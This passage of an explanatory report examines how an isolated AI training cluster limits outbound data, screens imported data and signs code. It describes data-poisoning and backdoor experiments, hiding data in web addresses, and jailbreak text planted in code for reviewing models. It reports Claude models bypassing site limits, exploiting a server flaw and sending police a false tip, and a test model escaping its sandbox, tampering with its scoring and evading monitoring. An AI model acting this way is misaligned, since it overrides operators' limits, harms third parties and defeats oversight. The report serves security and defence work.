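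*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report, says the same ten controls were still in place. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits are among them. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits remained out of scope, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could currently stop them. It also expected the task to get harder as it took on computing capacity from providers whose security varies. Anthropic's experience shows that a developer can run some form of outbound limit for more than a year while training and selling frontier models, but not that a limit of around 250 kilobits per second is workable.

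### The SL5 rule

Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. Their draft standard therefore requires hardware to enforce the limit on everything that leaves an enclave. Developers are also supposed to track bandwidth use, look for unusual traffic patterns, test whether data can get out, and check for steganography (hiding data inside innocent-looking output). These measures might catch a thief earlier, but the cap determines how much a thief could take in the worst case.

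The rule depends on a stated assumption that covered models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Under the draft, a developer needs other controls if this isn't true. S / L has to be long enough to make theft impractical. It probably is for a few hundred researchers reading summaries and results, but it isn't for a public service. It may also stop being long enough for automated research, the use that most concerns the task force. A developer can run ten times as many agents next year without making the model ten times larger, so L rises while S stays the same.

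The draft suggests two ways to keep L down. The developer can move a system that handles a lot of data into the enclave, so its traffic never crosses the boundary. A program that scores rollouts is a good candidate, because it reads everything the model writes and returns a single number. The developer can also shrink outputs before they leave the enclave.

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens while designing an experiment but sends out only a 1,000-token plan for a weaker model to carry out. A link that could carry the full output of 300 agents can then serve 30,000. Removing only the agent's written reasoning saves less. If reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, the same link serves 3,000 agents, and they can still write the code themselves. The developer has to choose between sending more agents' work through the link and seeing more of what each agent did.

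Thiergart and colleagues give no number for the limit. It should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the developer expects, and their appendix lists the thresholds among the open questions. S is easy to estimate and the arithmetic is simple, but no frontier developer has published a measurement of L that covers agents, logs and experiments during a real training run. Without one, 250 kilobits per second is only the limit that a one-terabyte model and a one-year delay would require. Anything too large to send under the limit, such as a whole model being moved to another site, has to travel on encrypted physical media.

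### Secrets too small for a cap

A limit based on size does not protect the research ideas that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". These have no natural "size defense" because some amount to a few lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Fifty lines of 60 characters each come to 24,000 bits, which cross a 250-kilobit-per-second link in about a tenth of a second. Even at one bit per second, sending them would take less than seven hours.

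Some insights are much larger, such as the RAND team's example of a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But 50,000 lines of 40 characters each take only about a minute to send at 250 kilobits per second. A developer can't prevent this by lowering the limit, because any link that carries useful research results can also carry the research methods.

The size of a leak is also a poor guide to its value. Nearly all modern language models use the transformer architecture, which is built around the attention mechanism. Experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who steals such an improvement can use it in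 every later model.

A thief who steals training methods still needs accelerators, data and engineers to use them, while stolen weights are useful immediately. A cap therefore helps most against thieves who couldn't train a frontier model themselves. A state with large data centres of its own may gain more from the methods, and the cap won't slow it down.

Model outputs are also small enough to get through, and rivals can use them to train an imitation, a practice called distillation. The commentary on Anthropic's August report says the company counts an attack as successful distillation if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the imitation improves at high-risk tasks. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens, a 250-kilobit link carries 10,000 of them in about two hours.

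Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalising insights so that fewer machines hold them and fewer people know the whole method. At the highest levels, this can include separate shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect compartmentalisation to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does. Capping outbound data from the enclave helps protect insights a little, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

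## Getting data into an isolated cluster

An outbound limit doesn't restrict incoming data, but the developer still has to screen that data and then bring it into the isolated network, either over a one-way link or on drives. Training on video can take petabytes of data, while training on text takes a tenth of that or less.

### How much has to enter

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the company trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. A token's number fits in four bytes, so the whole set takes up about 62 terabytes. FineWeb, a public collection of web text that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released in 2024, has about as many tokens and takes up 44 terabytes in compressed form. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, or 144 terabytes at the same four bytes each. The leading American developers don't publish their totals,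 but even a set five times the size of Qwen3's would be smaller than a petabyte.

Images take more storage than text, and video takes far more. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned images. Shrunk to 40 kilobytes each, they would take up about 234 terabytes. For its Cosmos video models, NVIDIA (2025) gathered about 20 million hours of raw footage, which would take up 45 petabytes at 5 megabits per second, an ordinary streaming rate. NVIDIA then cut and filtered the footage into roughly 100 million clips of at most a minute for pretraining. Even if every clip lasted the full minute, they would total less than 4 petabytes at the same bitrate.

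A developer has to decide whether to filter data before or after bringing it into the cluster. For raw video, filtering outside cuts the transfer by a factor of ten or more. For text, there is a stronger case for filtering inside. The starting pool of DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways of filtering web text, holds 240 trillion tokens in 370 terabytes of compressed files, which a fast link can carry in a working day. Once the pool is inside, researchers can try new filters without another import, and the filtering method, which may be a valuable secret, stays off less protected machines. The drawback is that the developer also has to screen the pages it will later throw away.

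| What enters | Size | At 10 gigabits/s | At 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 36 trillion tokens of text | 144 terabytes | 32 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 5.85 billion small images | 234 terabytes | 2.2 days | 5.2 hours |
| DataComp-LM's unfiltered pool | 370 terabytes | 3.4 days | 8.2 hours |
| A large mixed collection | 10 petabytes | 93 days | 9.3 days |
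| 20 million hours of raw video | 45 petabytes | 14 months | 42 days |

The petabyte figures in descriptions of training clusters mostly refer to storage and traffic inside the cluster, not to data brought in. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 offered 240 petabytes across 7,500 servers, and one of its hardest jobs was absorbing bursts of checkpoint data. A checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, including its training state, can take about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes, so 700 checkpoints fill nearly ten petabytes. Repeated reading adds to the internal traffic. A run that reads the image collection ten times moves 2.3 petabytes from storage to the accelerators, although only 234 terabytes entered the cluster.

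Even connected clusters don't usually stream their training data from the internet, so isolation changes this step less than one might expect. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes copying data into local storage before training as typical, because it makes training faster.

### Links and drives

The times in the table assume that the link runs at full capacity with no losses. A one-way link needs spare capacity for error correction, so a cautious planner might add a fifth or more to these times. Text would still take well under a day on a 10-gigabit link. Engineers also prepare most pretraining data long before the run starts, so a nine-day transfer won't delay the run if it begins at least nine days ahead.

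For very large collections, shipping hard drives can be faster than using a network link. Ten petabytes fit on 334 drives of 30 terabytes each. Each drive writes about 250 megabytes per second, so it takes 33 hours to fill and another 33 to read at the other end. With a day for transport, the transfer takes under four days, compared with nine over a 100-gigabit link. That assumes the operators can fill and read all 334 drives at once. With slots for only 50, they need seven batches, and reading alone takes almost ten days. Moving a 60-terabyte text set on two drives also takes nearly four days, so the link is much faster for a collection of that size.

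Drives are less secure than a one-way link, because an attacker can tamper with their firmware before delivery. Staff also can't send drives back out to be refilled, since something inside the cluster could have written data to them, so a developer that moves petabytes this way has to keep or destroy every drive. A one-way link avoids both problems, and several links in parallel can match the speed of the drives.

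### Staging and screening

Screening outside data is harder than moving it. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart and colleagues) requires developers to hold all outside data in the staging area until automated software has checked it for poisoned data, jailbreaks and adversarial examples. Poisoned data changes what a model learns in training. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. The check covers anything a model might take as input, whatever its intended use, including evaluation questions, configuration files, audio and code. Code is included partly because developers increasingly use language models to review it, and an attacker can aim a comment in a file at the reviewing model.

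Data can enter the network if it passes the software's checks. The software quarantines anything that fails, that it can't process, or that gives an ambiguous result, and people then decide whether to clear or reject it. Developers set their own thresholds, with stricter ones for training data and infrastructure code. If the quarantine is too large to read in full, they may review a sample big enough to show whether detection works.

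This rule samples only quarantined files, so it measures how often the software raises false alarms but not how much hostile material it lets through. To measure that, a developer would have to plant poisoned files of its own and count how many the software misses, though this tests only the tricks the developer has thought of.

According to the draft, detection "remains an open research problem", and the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, the kind SL5 is supposed to stop. Thiergart and colleagues still require the staging area, but they tell developers to invest in detection research and list the feasibility of reliable detection among their main open questions. They also worry about an attacker who tampers with software and training data together, so that each change helps the other.

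Isolation gives some protection against a poisoned model. Many attacks create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a particular trigger appears in the model's input. An attacker can type the trigger into a public model, but on an isolated network it has to arrive in later data or be something the model will process anyway, such as a date or the name of a common program. Sabotage is a larger worry than theft here, because a poisoned model can covertly spoil research without sending any data out of the cluster.

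### How much people would have to read

A dataset of fifteen trillion tokens contains about ten billion documents if the average document has 1,500 tokens. If the screening software flags 0.01 per cent of them, reviewers have a million documents to read. At a minute each, that takes about 16,700 hours, or eight person-years, which a hundred people could complete in a month. At a flag rate of 1 per cent, the work would take more than 800 person-years, so no developer could read the whole dataset.

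For ordinary web text, the developer can delete every document the software flags without having people review them all. This would remove 0.01 per cent of the collection and hardly affect the model. Reviewing a sample of 10,000 documents, which takes one person about a month, would show whether the software was removing something important, such as most of the text in one language. Human review matters more for small and expensive collections. If a developer buys 10,000 expert-written tasks and the software flags a tenth of them, it won't want to discard that much of what it paid for. At an hour per task, checking them takes 1,000 hours.

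AI can do some of the reviewing. In September 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts, nearly 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed all the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person working full time about 77 years at a minute each. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

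So two-stage screening is practical at this scale, but Anthropic's task was easier than a staging area's would be, because nobody had tried to hide the traces it was looking for. Poisoned data may be written to look ordinary, and a document can also be written to jailbreak the model that screens it. Anthropic also had trouble collecting the right material. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that turned out to have had internet access, and that set contained the fourth incident.

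### How little poisoned data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team that included staff from AISI and Anthropic, tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had long assumed so, which would make large models harder to poison. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with the opening of a real document, followed by a short trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

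A hundred poisoned documents didn't work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no noticeable protection. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens. In a collection of ten billion documents, 250 is one in 40 million.

The experiment used a crude attack. Ordinary quality filters would probably remove pages of random tokens, and making a model produce gibberish is much less useful to a spy than making it write subtly flawed code. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion weights, and the number of poisoned documents needed might start to rise at some size. But if that number stays roughly constant, screening has to limit how many poisoned documents get through, and catching a high percentage may not be enough. Software that catches 90 per cent would leave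 25 of 250 poisoned documents, too few for this backdoor. An attacker who expects that can plant 2,500, so that 250 get through. That is still only one document in four million, and anyone who controls a few websites could publish that many.

Another experiment from 2025 used data with nothing visibly wrong in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were numbers in a fixed format, and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The second copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training. AI classifiers failed to detect the trait in the numbers. A similar procedure passed on harmful tendencies from a misaligned model.

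This effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different starting points, so a stranger who posts numbers on the web can't easily exploit it. The effect matters more for a developer's own synthetic data. A developer that keeps its best model on an isolated network will probably still serve related models to the public, and may want to import their outputs as training data. If an attacker has tampered with a public model, the developer may not be able to tell by reading those outputs. It is safer to generate synthetic data inside the isolated network, or to record which model produced each file and reject files from models the developer can't vouch for.

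### Live access to the web

Most pretraining data can wait in a staging area for a week without much harm. Reinforcement learning also uses inputs that respond to what the model does, and the web is the hardest of these to replace. A model that is learning to research a question or book a flight has to request a page, read it and choose the next one.

Each request for a web page also sends data out of the cluster. A web address of 2,000 characters can carry about 12,000 bits of hidden data. If a thousand agents each request one page per second, they can send out 12 megabits per second in the addresses alone, enough to copy a terabyte in under eight days. Restricting which addresses the agents may use helps only if they can't get around the restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening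 services to bypass limits in the tool that fetches web pages for it.

The usual substitute for the live web is a copy of web pages stored inside the cluster. A billion pages at 2.5 megabytes each, including images and scripts, come to 2.5 petabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in a little over two days. A search engine running on the copy lets the model practise finding and reading information. The copy goes out of date, but a developer could refresh the most useful part every week. For much of the work of training models to do research, old pages may even be preferable, because the right answer doesn't change between attempts.

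Copied pages are a poor replacement for interactive sites. A saved page from an airline shows a booking form, but there is no server behind it to process the booking. Developers can build working imitations of common kinds of site, such as shops, forums and code repositories, and run thousands of them inside the cluster. They can also have another language model generate the site's responses, as Anthropic did for some of its safety tests. Imitations are easy to reset after each attempt, and nothing the model does in them affects a real person. However, they leave out much of the web's variety, including odd layouts, pop-ups, slow servers and the millions of small sites that nobody will bother to imitate, so a model trained only on imitations may learn their quirks.

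An incomplete copy of the web can also train a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that training environments which a model can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. It adds that agents often look for other ways to finish a task when their target is offline. A copied web with missing pages produces thousands of impossible tasks unless someone checks that each one can still be solved.

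### Task environments from outside suppliers

Developers buy many reinforcement learning tasks from specialist companies. If the supplier delivers the whole environment as files, including the scoring program, the developer can pass it through staging and run it inside the cluster. Some suppliers prefer to keep the environment on their own servers, because this protects their work and lets them correct it at any time. A developer with an isolated cluster has to refuse these arrangements or pay for a version it can copy.

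Isolation also slows down help from the supplier. Many faults in a task appear only when a strong model tries it and finds a way to score without doing the work. The supplier can't look at those attempts, so someone inside has to describe the fault without disclosing the model's output, send the description out and wait for a corrected version to go through screening. As a result, more faults will either stay in the training mix for longer or have to be fixed by the developer's own engineers.

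Anthropic's experience suggests that the environments would have many faults. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month to rebuild the software and the review process. In that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to scoring programs that a model could fool. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

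To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems, tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's production models did not behave this badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Nobody had poisoned these environments, so a supplier working for a hostile state could presumably do worse on purpose. A scoring program with a deliberate loophole would look much like an honest mistake.

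Isolation would delay each correction, but vetting is the slow part, and Anthropic found it needed vetting even with a connected cluster. A developer that already certifies every environment before use has done most of what a staging area requires.

### Human feedback and user data

In the most common form of human feedback, a person reads two answers from the model and picks the better one. Large numbers of contractors often do this work from home, where they cannot connect to an isolated network. The developer can either bring some of them into its secure offices, which requires vetting or escorting them, or take answers out of the cluster for them to read.

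The amount of data is small. Each comparison contains two answers, typically about 36,000 bits in total, so 100,000 comparisons would leave a weight enclave in four hours at 250 kilobits per second. Moving them out of the wider isolated network is more awkward, because they would have to be reviewed and then carried out on discs.

Human feedback can be collected in batches. Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 weekly in 2023 and updated the model between batches. The main drawback is that the ratings describe last week's model. As the model improves, it makes kinds of mistakes the raters haven't seen, and a scoring model trained on their choices becomes less reliable. Developers can compensate by having an AI model inside the network do most of the rating, with a small group of vetted staff checking it. Expert feedback is harder to replace, since a developer may want an hour from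 a particular surgeon or mathematician who has no reason to go through months of vetting.

Customer data also reaches an isolated developer late, because the public service runs elsewhere and its conversation records can only come in as batches. Anyone can become a customer and write anything, so these records give attackers an easy way to get poisoned data into the cluster. The records also contain many real jailbreak attempts. The draft standard tells developers to keep jailbreaks out, but a safety team needs examples of them to train a model to resist them. Developers would need a labelled exception for this material, with limits on which models may read it.

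An isolated developer can't reproduce a fast loop between users and training. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes such a loop at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor releases a new version of its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, records which suggestions users accept, and trains on the results. A full cycle takes one and a half to two hours. New weights have to leave the training cluster several times a day, so the method is incompatible with a weight enclave. A developer could still use it on smaller models outside the enclave, and later bring in the recorded choices to train the protected model.

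### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. On 9 October, the company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. Besides the link-shortening cases, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic will not restore access until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

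Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about having seen someone in the area. Its instructions forbade logging in, buying things or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. A saved copy of the page would have provided the same layout and form, and the tip would have reached nobody. However, someone would first have had to choose which pages to save, and selecting pages at random from the live web avoids that work.

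Other tests had already moved offline. Under Anthropic's August guidance, cybersecurity evaluations should by default run without internet access and connect only to the model itself. Testers who need the internet have to arrange it with the company, which then considers whether it can detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that live internet access was standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests when Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, but no longer is.

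Anthropic does not appear to have published an estimate of how many evaluations the October suspension delayed, or how much less it now learns from them. The suspension covers evaluations rather than training, and it keeps the model off the web without disconnecting the cluster from Anthropic's other systems. For training, the nearest evidence is from the summer, when the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks while engineers built software to detect and block escape attempts. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

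## Changing code and repairing failures during a run

Engineers can prepare most training data weeks ahead, but they can't schedule breakdowns or bugs. The accelerators in a pretraining run work in lockstep, so one failure can stop thousands of them. Engineers or automated tools must then find the cause, remove the faulty machine or correct the code, and restart from the last checkpoint. Engineers also stop runs on purpose to install better code. Isolation makes little difference to replacing a broken machine if a tested spare is already inside the cluster, but it can add hours to a code change.

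### How often runs stop

Meta's largest Llama 3 model is the usual reference point for failure rates. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the South Korean infrastructure company Lablup, reports that Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on up to 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused most of them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter interval of 2.78 hours for the same run, which works out to 466 stops and so probably includes about 47 planned ones. At the same failure rate per accelerator, a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop about every half hour, and Lablup cites a separate estimate that agrees. No team could handle that many stops by hand, so recovery at this scale has to be automatic whether or not the cluster is isolated.

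Meta had already automated much of the work of handling failures on its research clusters. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4 million jobs that ran over 11 months on two clusters with 24,000 accelerators between them. Software checked every machine every five minutes. If it found a serious fault, it took the machine out of service and put the job back in the queue. Finding the cause was harder. A common error occurs when a machine waits several minutes for the others to finish a shared operation. The network may have failed, or another machine may be stuck loading data, and the machine that reports the error may be working correctly.

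ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published the most detailed counts of training incidents. Wan and colleagues recorded every incident in 778,135 language-model training jobs at the company over three months.

| Kind of incident | Examples | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear error | Accelerator errors, overloaded processors, full disks | 39,687 | 72% |
| Failure without a clear error | Jobs that hang, slow down or produce invalid numbers | 6,096 | 11% |
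| Deliberate restart | Changes to code or data | 9,582 | 17% |

Most of those jobs were small. The paper also describes two large runs on 9,600 accelerators. One trained a model of more than 70 billion weights for three months and had 175 incidents, of which 20 were deliberate changes. The other trained a model of more than 200 billion weights for one month and had 125 incidents, of which 31 were deliberate changes. The second model had a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. It needed much more custom code, so its engineers made a deliberate change about once a day.

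Hardware faults and software bugs often produce the same symptoms. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents with three common symptoms over one month in ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 accelerators. Infrastructure caused 45 and the company's own code caused 47. Among 62 cases of illegal memory access, in which a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use, 41 came from code and 21 from infrastructure faults such as broken equipment. An engineer can't tell from this error alone whether to replace a machine or fix a program.

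Lablup's own data comes from a smaller cluster of 504 accelerators in 63 machines, on which the company Upstage trained a model of 102 billion weights in 2025. The researchers combined 55 days of measurements with 73 days of operating logs. They found 17 failure events, and training sessions ended abnormally about every 56 hours. Each time, the run lost about an hour of progress, and reloading took another 33 minutes on average. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries got the run going again and 3.3 hours when people did, but this compares only four automatic recoveries with 17 manual ones. One series of retries failed 30 times in a row, and eight of the 12 series failed altogether, mostly because of software or network problems that restarting couldn't fix.

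### Why engineers change the code mid-run

A developer could avoid most code reviews by freezing the training program on the first day, but the run would take longer. ByteDance started both of its large runs with a basic version of the code and improved it as they went. By the end, the first run used its accelerators 1.25 times as efficiently as at the start, and the second 1.58 times. If efficiency in the second run rose evenly over the month, the same training would have taken nearly 39 days with the original code instead of 30.

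Some bugs also appear only after a run starts. In 2025 OpenAI published a video conversation with staff who trained GPT-4.5. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes with quotations from the video, records that the company almost always launches a run with unresolved problems. The GPT-4.5 run had several open bugs with seemingly unrelated symptoms, including a crash that occurred only once in hundreds or thousands of steps. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the actual cause got the fewest votes.

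The fault was in a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library on which most AI training code is built. OpenAI had written its own code for the most important operations and used PyTorch's for the rest. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking training runs, identifies the function as torch.sum. According to the Japanese company TIMEWELL, it accessed memory incorrectly, but only with certain data and on a rarely used code path. An engineer found the fault by reading through code paths that most users never reach. Fixing it removed all the symptoms at once.

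Better review before launch might not have caught this bug, because the faulty code was in a widely used library and looked harmless. A test on a smaller model with different data could have missed it too. The fix was tiny and the effort went into finding the bug, so an isolated developer has to make both diagnosis and signing fast.

### The rules for code in a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues propose that a weight enclave run only signed code that has been tested to a standard suited to attackers with a state's resources. To sign a file, software computes a short fingerprint of its contents and combines this with a secret key. A machine with the matching public key can verify that the secret key's holder approved the file and that nobody has altered it since, because changing even one character makes the signature invalid.

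The accelerators perform this check themselves and also apply it to kernels, the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations on the chip. An attacker might still leak data by running approved kernels in an unintended order. The draft standard suggests that firmware could enforce an approved sequence, or that developers could merge operations into larger kernels and verify those. Whether either method works for real training is still unknown.

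Requiring signed kernels is a problem because many training programs compile kernels as they run, to suit the size and shape of the data, and a kernel compiled inside the enclave has no signature. The developer can compile and sign every variant beforehand, which takes planning, or put a trusted compiler in the enclave that signs its own output, although an attacker who took over that compiler could get anything signed.

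The ban on interactive coding rules out notebooks and command lines in which an engineer types code and runs it immediately. It presumably also rules out debuggers that can run arbitrary commands. On an ordinary cluster, engineers use such tools to add a line of logging, see what happens and try again. In the enclave, each new line of logging needs its own signature unless the signed program already has a switch for it.

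Some changes don't need new code. ByteDance's engineers often skipped a troublesome batch of data or adjusted a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A signed program can read such settings from a file and reject values outside the limits the reviewers approved. Those limits have to be narrow, because a settings file that is flexible enough is effectively a programming language.

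The draft also requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, and at least one of them must hold the top vetting level if the operation involves weights. The developer decides which commands count as sensitive. If every restart did, a large run might need two people at a console every half hour, all night. It makes more sense for them to approve the recovery program once and let it restart the run automatically.

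### A fix from symptom to restart

The table shows how a crash like the one in GPT-4.5's training run would be handled in an enclave. The copy used for rehearsal is in the wider isolated network and runs a lower-risk model.

| Step | Place | How to shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the crash and collect error records | Enclave | Automate |
| Test the hardware, replace suspect machines and restart | Enclave | Automate, with spares tested in advance |
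| Return to an earlier version of the code | Enclave | Automate, with old signed versions kept ready |
| Find the cause | Both zones | Prepare signed diagnostic tools in advance |
| Write the fix | Wider network | Automate in part, with AI |
| Test the fix | Wider network | Rehearse on the copy |
| Review and sign | Wider network | Automate the tests but not the final approval |
| Install the fix and restart | Enclave | Automate, after rehearsing on the copy |

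The first three steps are often enough. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 accelerators each, removing a machine that had failed a routine check resolved 33 per cent of failures, trying again resolved 23 per cent, and going back to older code resolved 9 per cent. These steps need no new signature if the recovery software and the old versions are already signed. An old version should stay available only while it has no known security hole, because an attacker could otherwise force the cluster back to a vulnerable version.

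A slow link hinders diagnosis more. A full copy of one accelerator's memory can take up 192 gigabytes, which would take 71 days to send over a 250-kilobit-per-second link, and it would contain part of the weights. Stack traces, which list the functions each process was running, are much smaller. If 9,600 processes each produce 10 kilobytes, sending all the traces takes about 51 minutes. ByteDance's software groups identical traces, on the assumption that most machines are healthy and doing the same thing. Engineers want to see the distinct traces first, and sending 20 of them takes under seven seconds.

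Sometimes the engineer needs the full records and has to go into the enclave to read them with approved tools. The developer could also have a model inside the enclave read the logs at full speed and write a short diagnosis, which suits the link well because only the diagnosis has to leave. But the diagnosis may be wrong if an attacker has planted text in the logs.

A rehearsal finds many mistakes before they reach the main cluster, but not those that depend on scale. Lablup's partners tested their system on two to four machines without serious trouble. With 60 machines, the program took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes, because thousands of small reads overwhelmed the storage system. A full-size rehearsal cluster would catch such faults but would roughly double the hardware cost. Reserving short periods on the main cluster to test signed code before a long run would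 be cheaper.

Installing the fix is quick. ByteDance's software updates code on the machines already in use, which took an average of 57 seconds in the company's two large runs. In separate tests on 16,384 accelerators, this was almost 12 times as fast as releasing all the machines and scheduling the job again. The checkpoint still has to load, but on a well-run cluster both steps together take less time than a careful review.

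### What waiting costs

If a run needs one new fix a day and stops until the fix is signed, a two-hour signing delay takes up 2/24, or about 8 per cent, of the run's time. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, 100,000 accelerators cost $200,000 an hour, so each delay costs $400,000. Over 90 days, the delays total seven and a half days and cost $36 million.

One fix a day matches the rate in the busier of ByteDance's two large runs. The other run had 20 changes in three months, so two-hour waits would have taken up less than 2 per cent of its time. The share of time lost is n × p × w / 24, where n is the number of fixes a day, p is the fraction of them that stop the run, and w is the wait in hours. The 8 per cent figure assumes that every fix stops the run (p = 1), which is pessimistic.

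ByteDance keeps p low by sorting its changes. Engineers stop the run immediately for an urgent bug fix. Other changes go in at the next restart after a failure, or after 24 hours by default if nothing has failed. Failures stopped the busier run about every eight hours, which leaves plenty of time for a two-hour review while the accelerators keep working. If only one fix in five has to stop the run, the loss falls from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent. Reverting to the last good version also helps, because training can continue more slowly, or without a new feature, while reviewers check the fix.

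Long waits are a problem even if they are rare. A serious bug found at 8 p.m. costs $2.4 million if the fix has to wait 12 hours for reviewers to come to work. Ten extra reviewers at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year, less than the cost of eight two-hour waits. A developer with a cluster of this size should therefore staff its signing office around the clock. It can also use the idle accelerators for other approved work during a wait, such as evaluating checkpoints.

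Review makes up for some of the time it takes, because testing prevents some of the failures that faulty code would cause. ByteDance had to undo faulty code 12 times in the first run and 14 times in the second, roughly once for every two deliberate changes. The two-hour figure is an assumption, since Thiergart and colleagues set no time limit for review and no frontier developer has published how long it takes to sign code to this standard.

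### Imported software packages

Training software depends on many outside packages, and new hardware often needs the newest versions. Lablup's partners ran a development build of PyTorch dated 30 August 2025 because they were early users of NVIDIA's B200 accelerators, which other tools didn't yet fully support. An isolated developer would therefore want to import software quickly just when it has had the least testing.

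The usual solution is an internal package collection. Staff import a package and everything it depends on through the staging area, scan them, and store fixed versions in the wider network. Programmers there can install what they like from the collection, but a package that will run in the enclave must also pass the stricter testing and signing. Developers can reduce this work by removing packages the training program doesn't need, such as visualisation tools, which can stay in the wider network.

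For critical components, the draft recommends keeping the source code, build scripts and tests so that the developer can maintain the software itself. If it found a bug like OpenAI's, an engineer could then fix the company's own copy of PyTorch without waiting for a new public release. The developer could also report the bug to PyTorch's maintainers, but would first have to check that the report doesn't reveal how it trains its models.

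Developers can't do the same with accelerator firmware. Under the draft, accelerators in the enclave accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and the developer must assess an update before installing it. This stops an intruder from replacing the firmware, but it also means the developer depends on the manufacturer for every fix. The developer can first run the new version for a few days on a sample of machines outside the enclave. This test is sensible even without the enclave's rules. *From bare metal to a 70B model*, the AI company Imbue's account of setting up 4,088 accelerators, reports that firmware upgrades could disrupt the whole network, especially if only half the machines received them.

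### Vendors' remote support

On a connected cluster, equipment makers can look at live measurements and help. Five organisations shared one monitoring system on Lablup's cluster: a cloud operator, a model developer, Lablup itself, NVIDIA and the storage company VAST Data. During the slow start, the application logs showed only a delay, and each machine's network traffic looked normal. The teams found the cause by comparing their records on a common timeline. After changes to both the application and the storage system, starting took less than eight minutes.

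An isolated network rules out this kind of remote access. The developer can send selected measurements to the vendor after review, but the vendor's first reply is often a request for more measurements, and each exchange may take a day. Bringing the vendor's engineers on site is faster. Having a few of them work there permanently is probably quickest, but the developer would have to vet them like its own staff and persuade the vendor to spare them.

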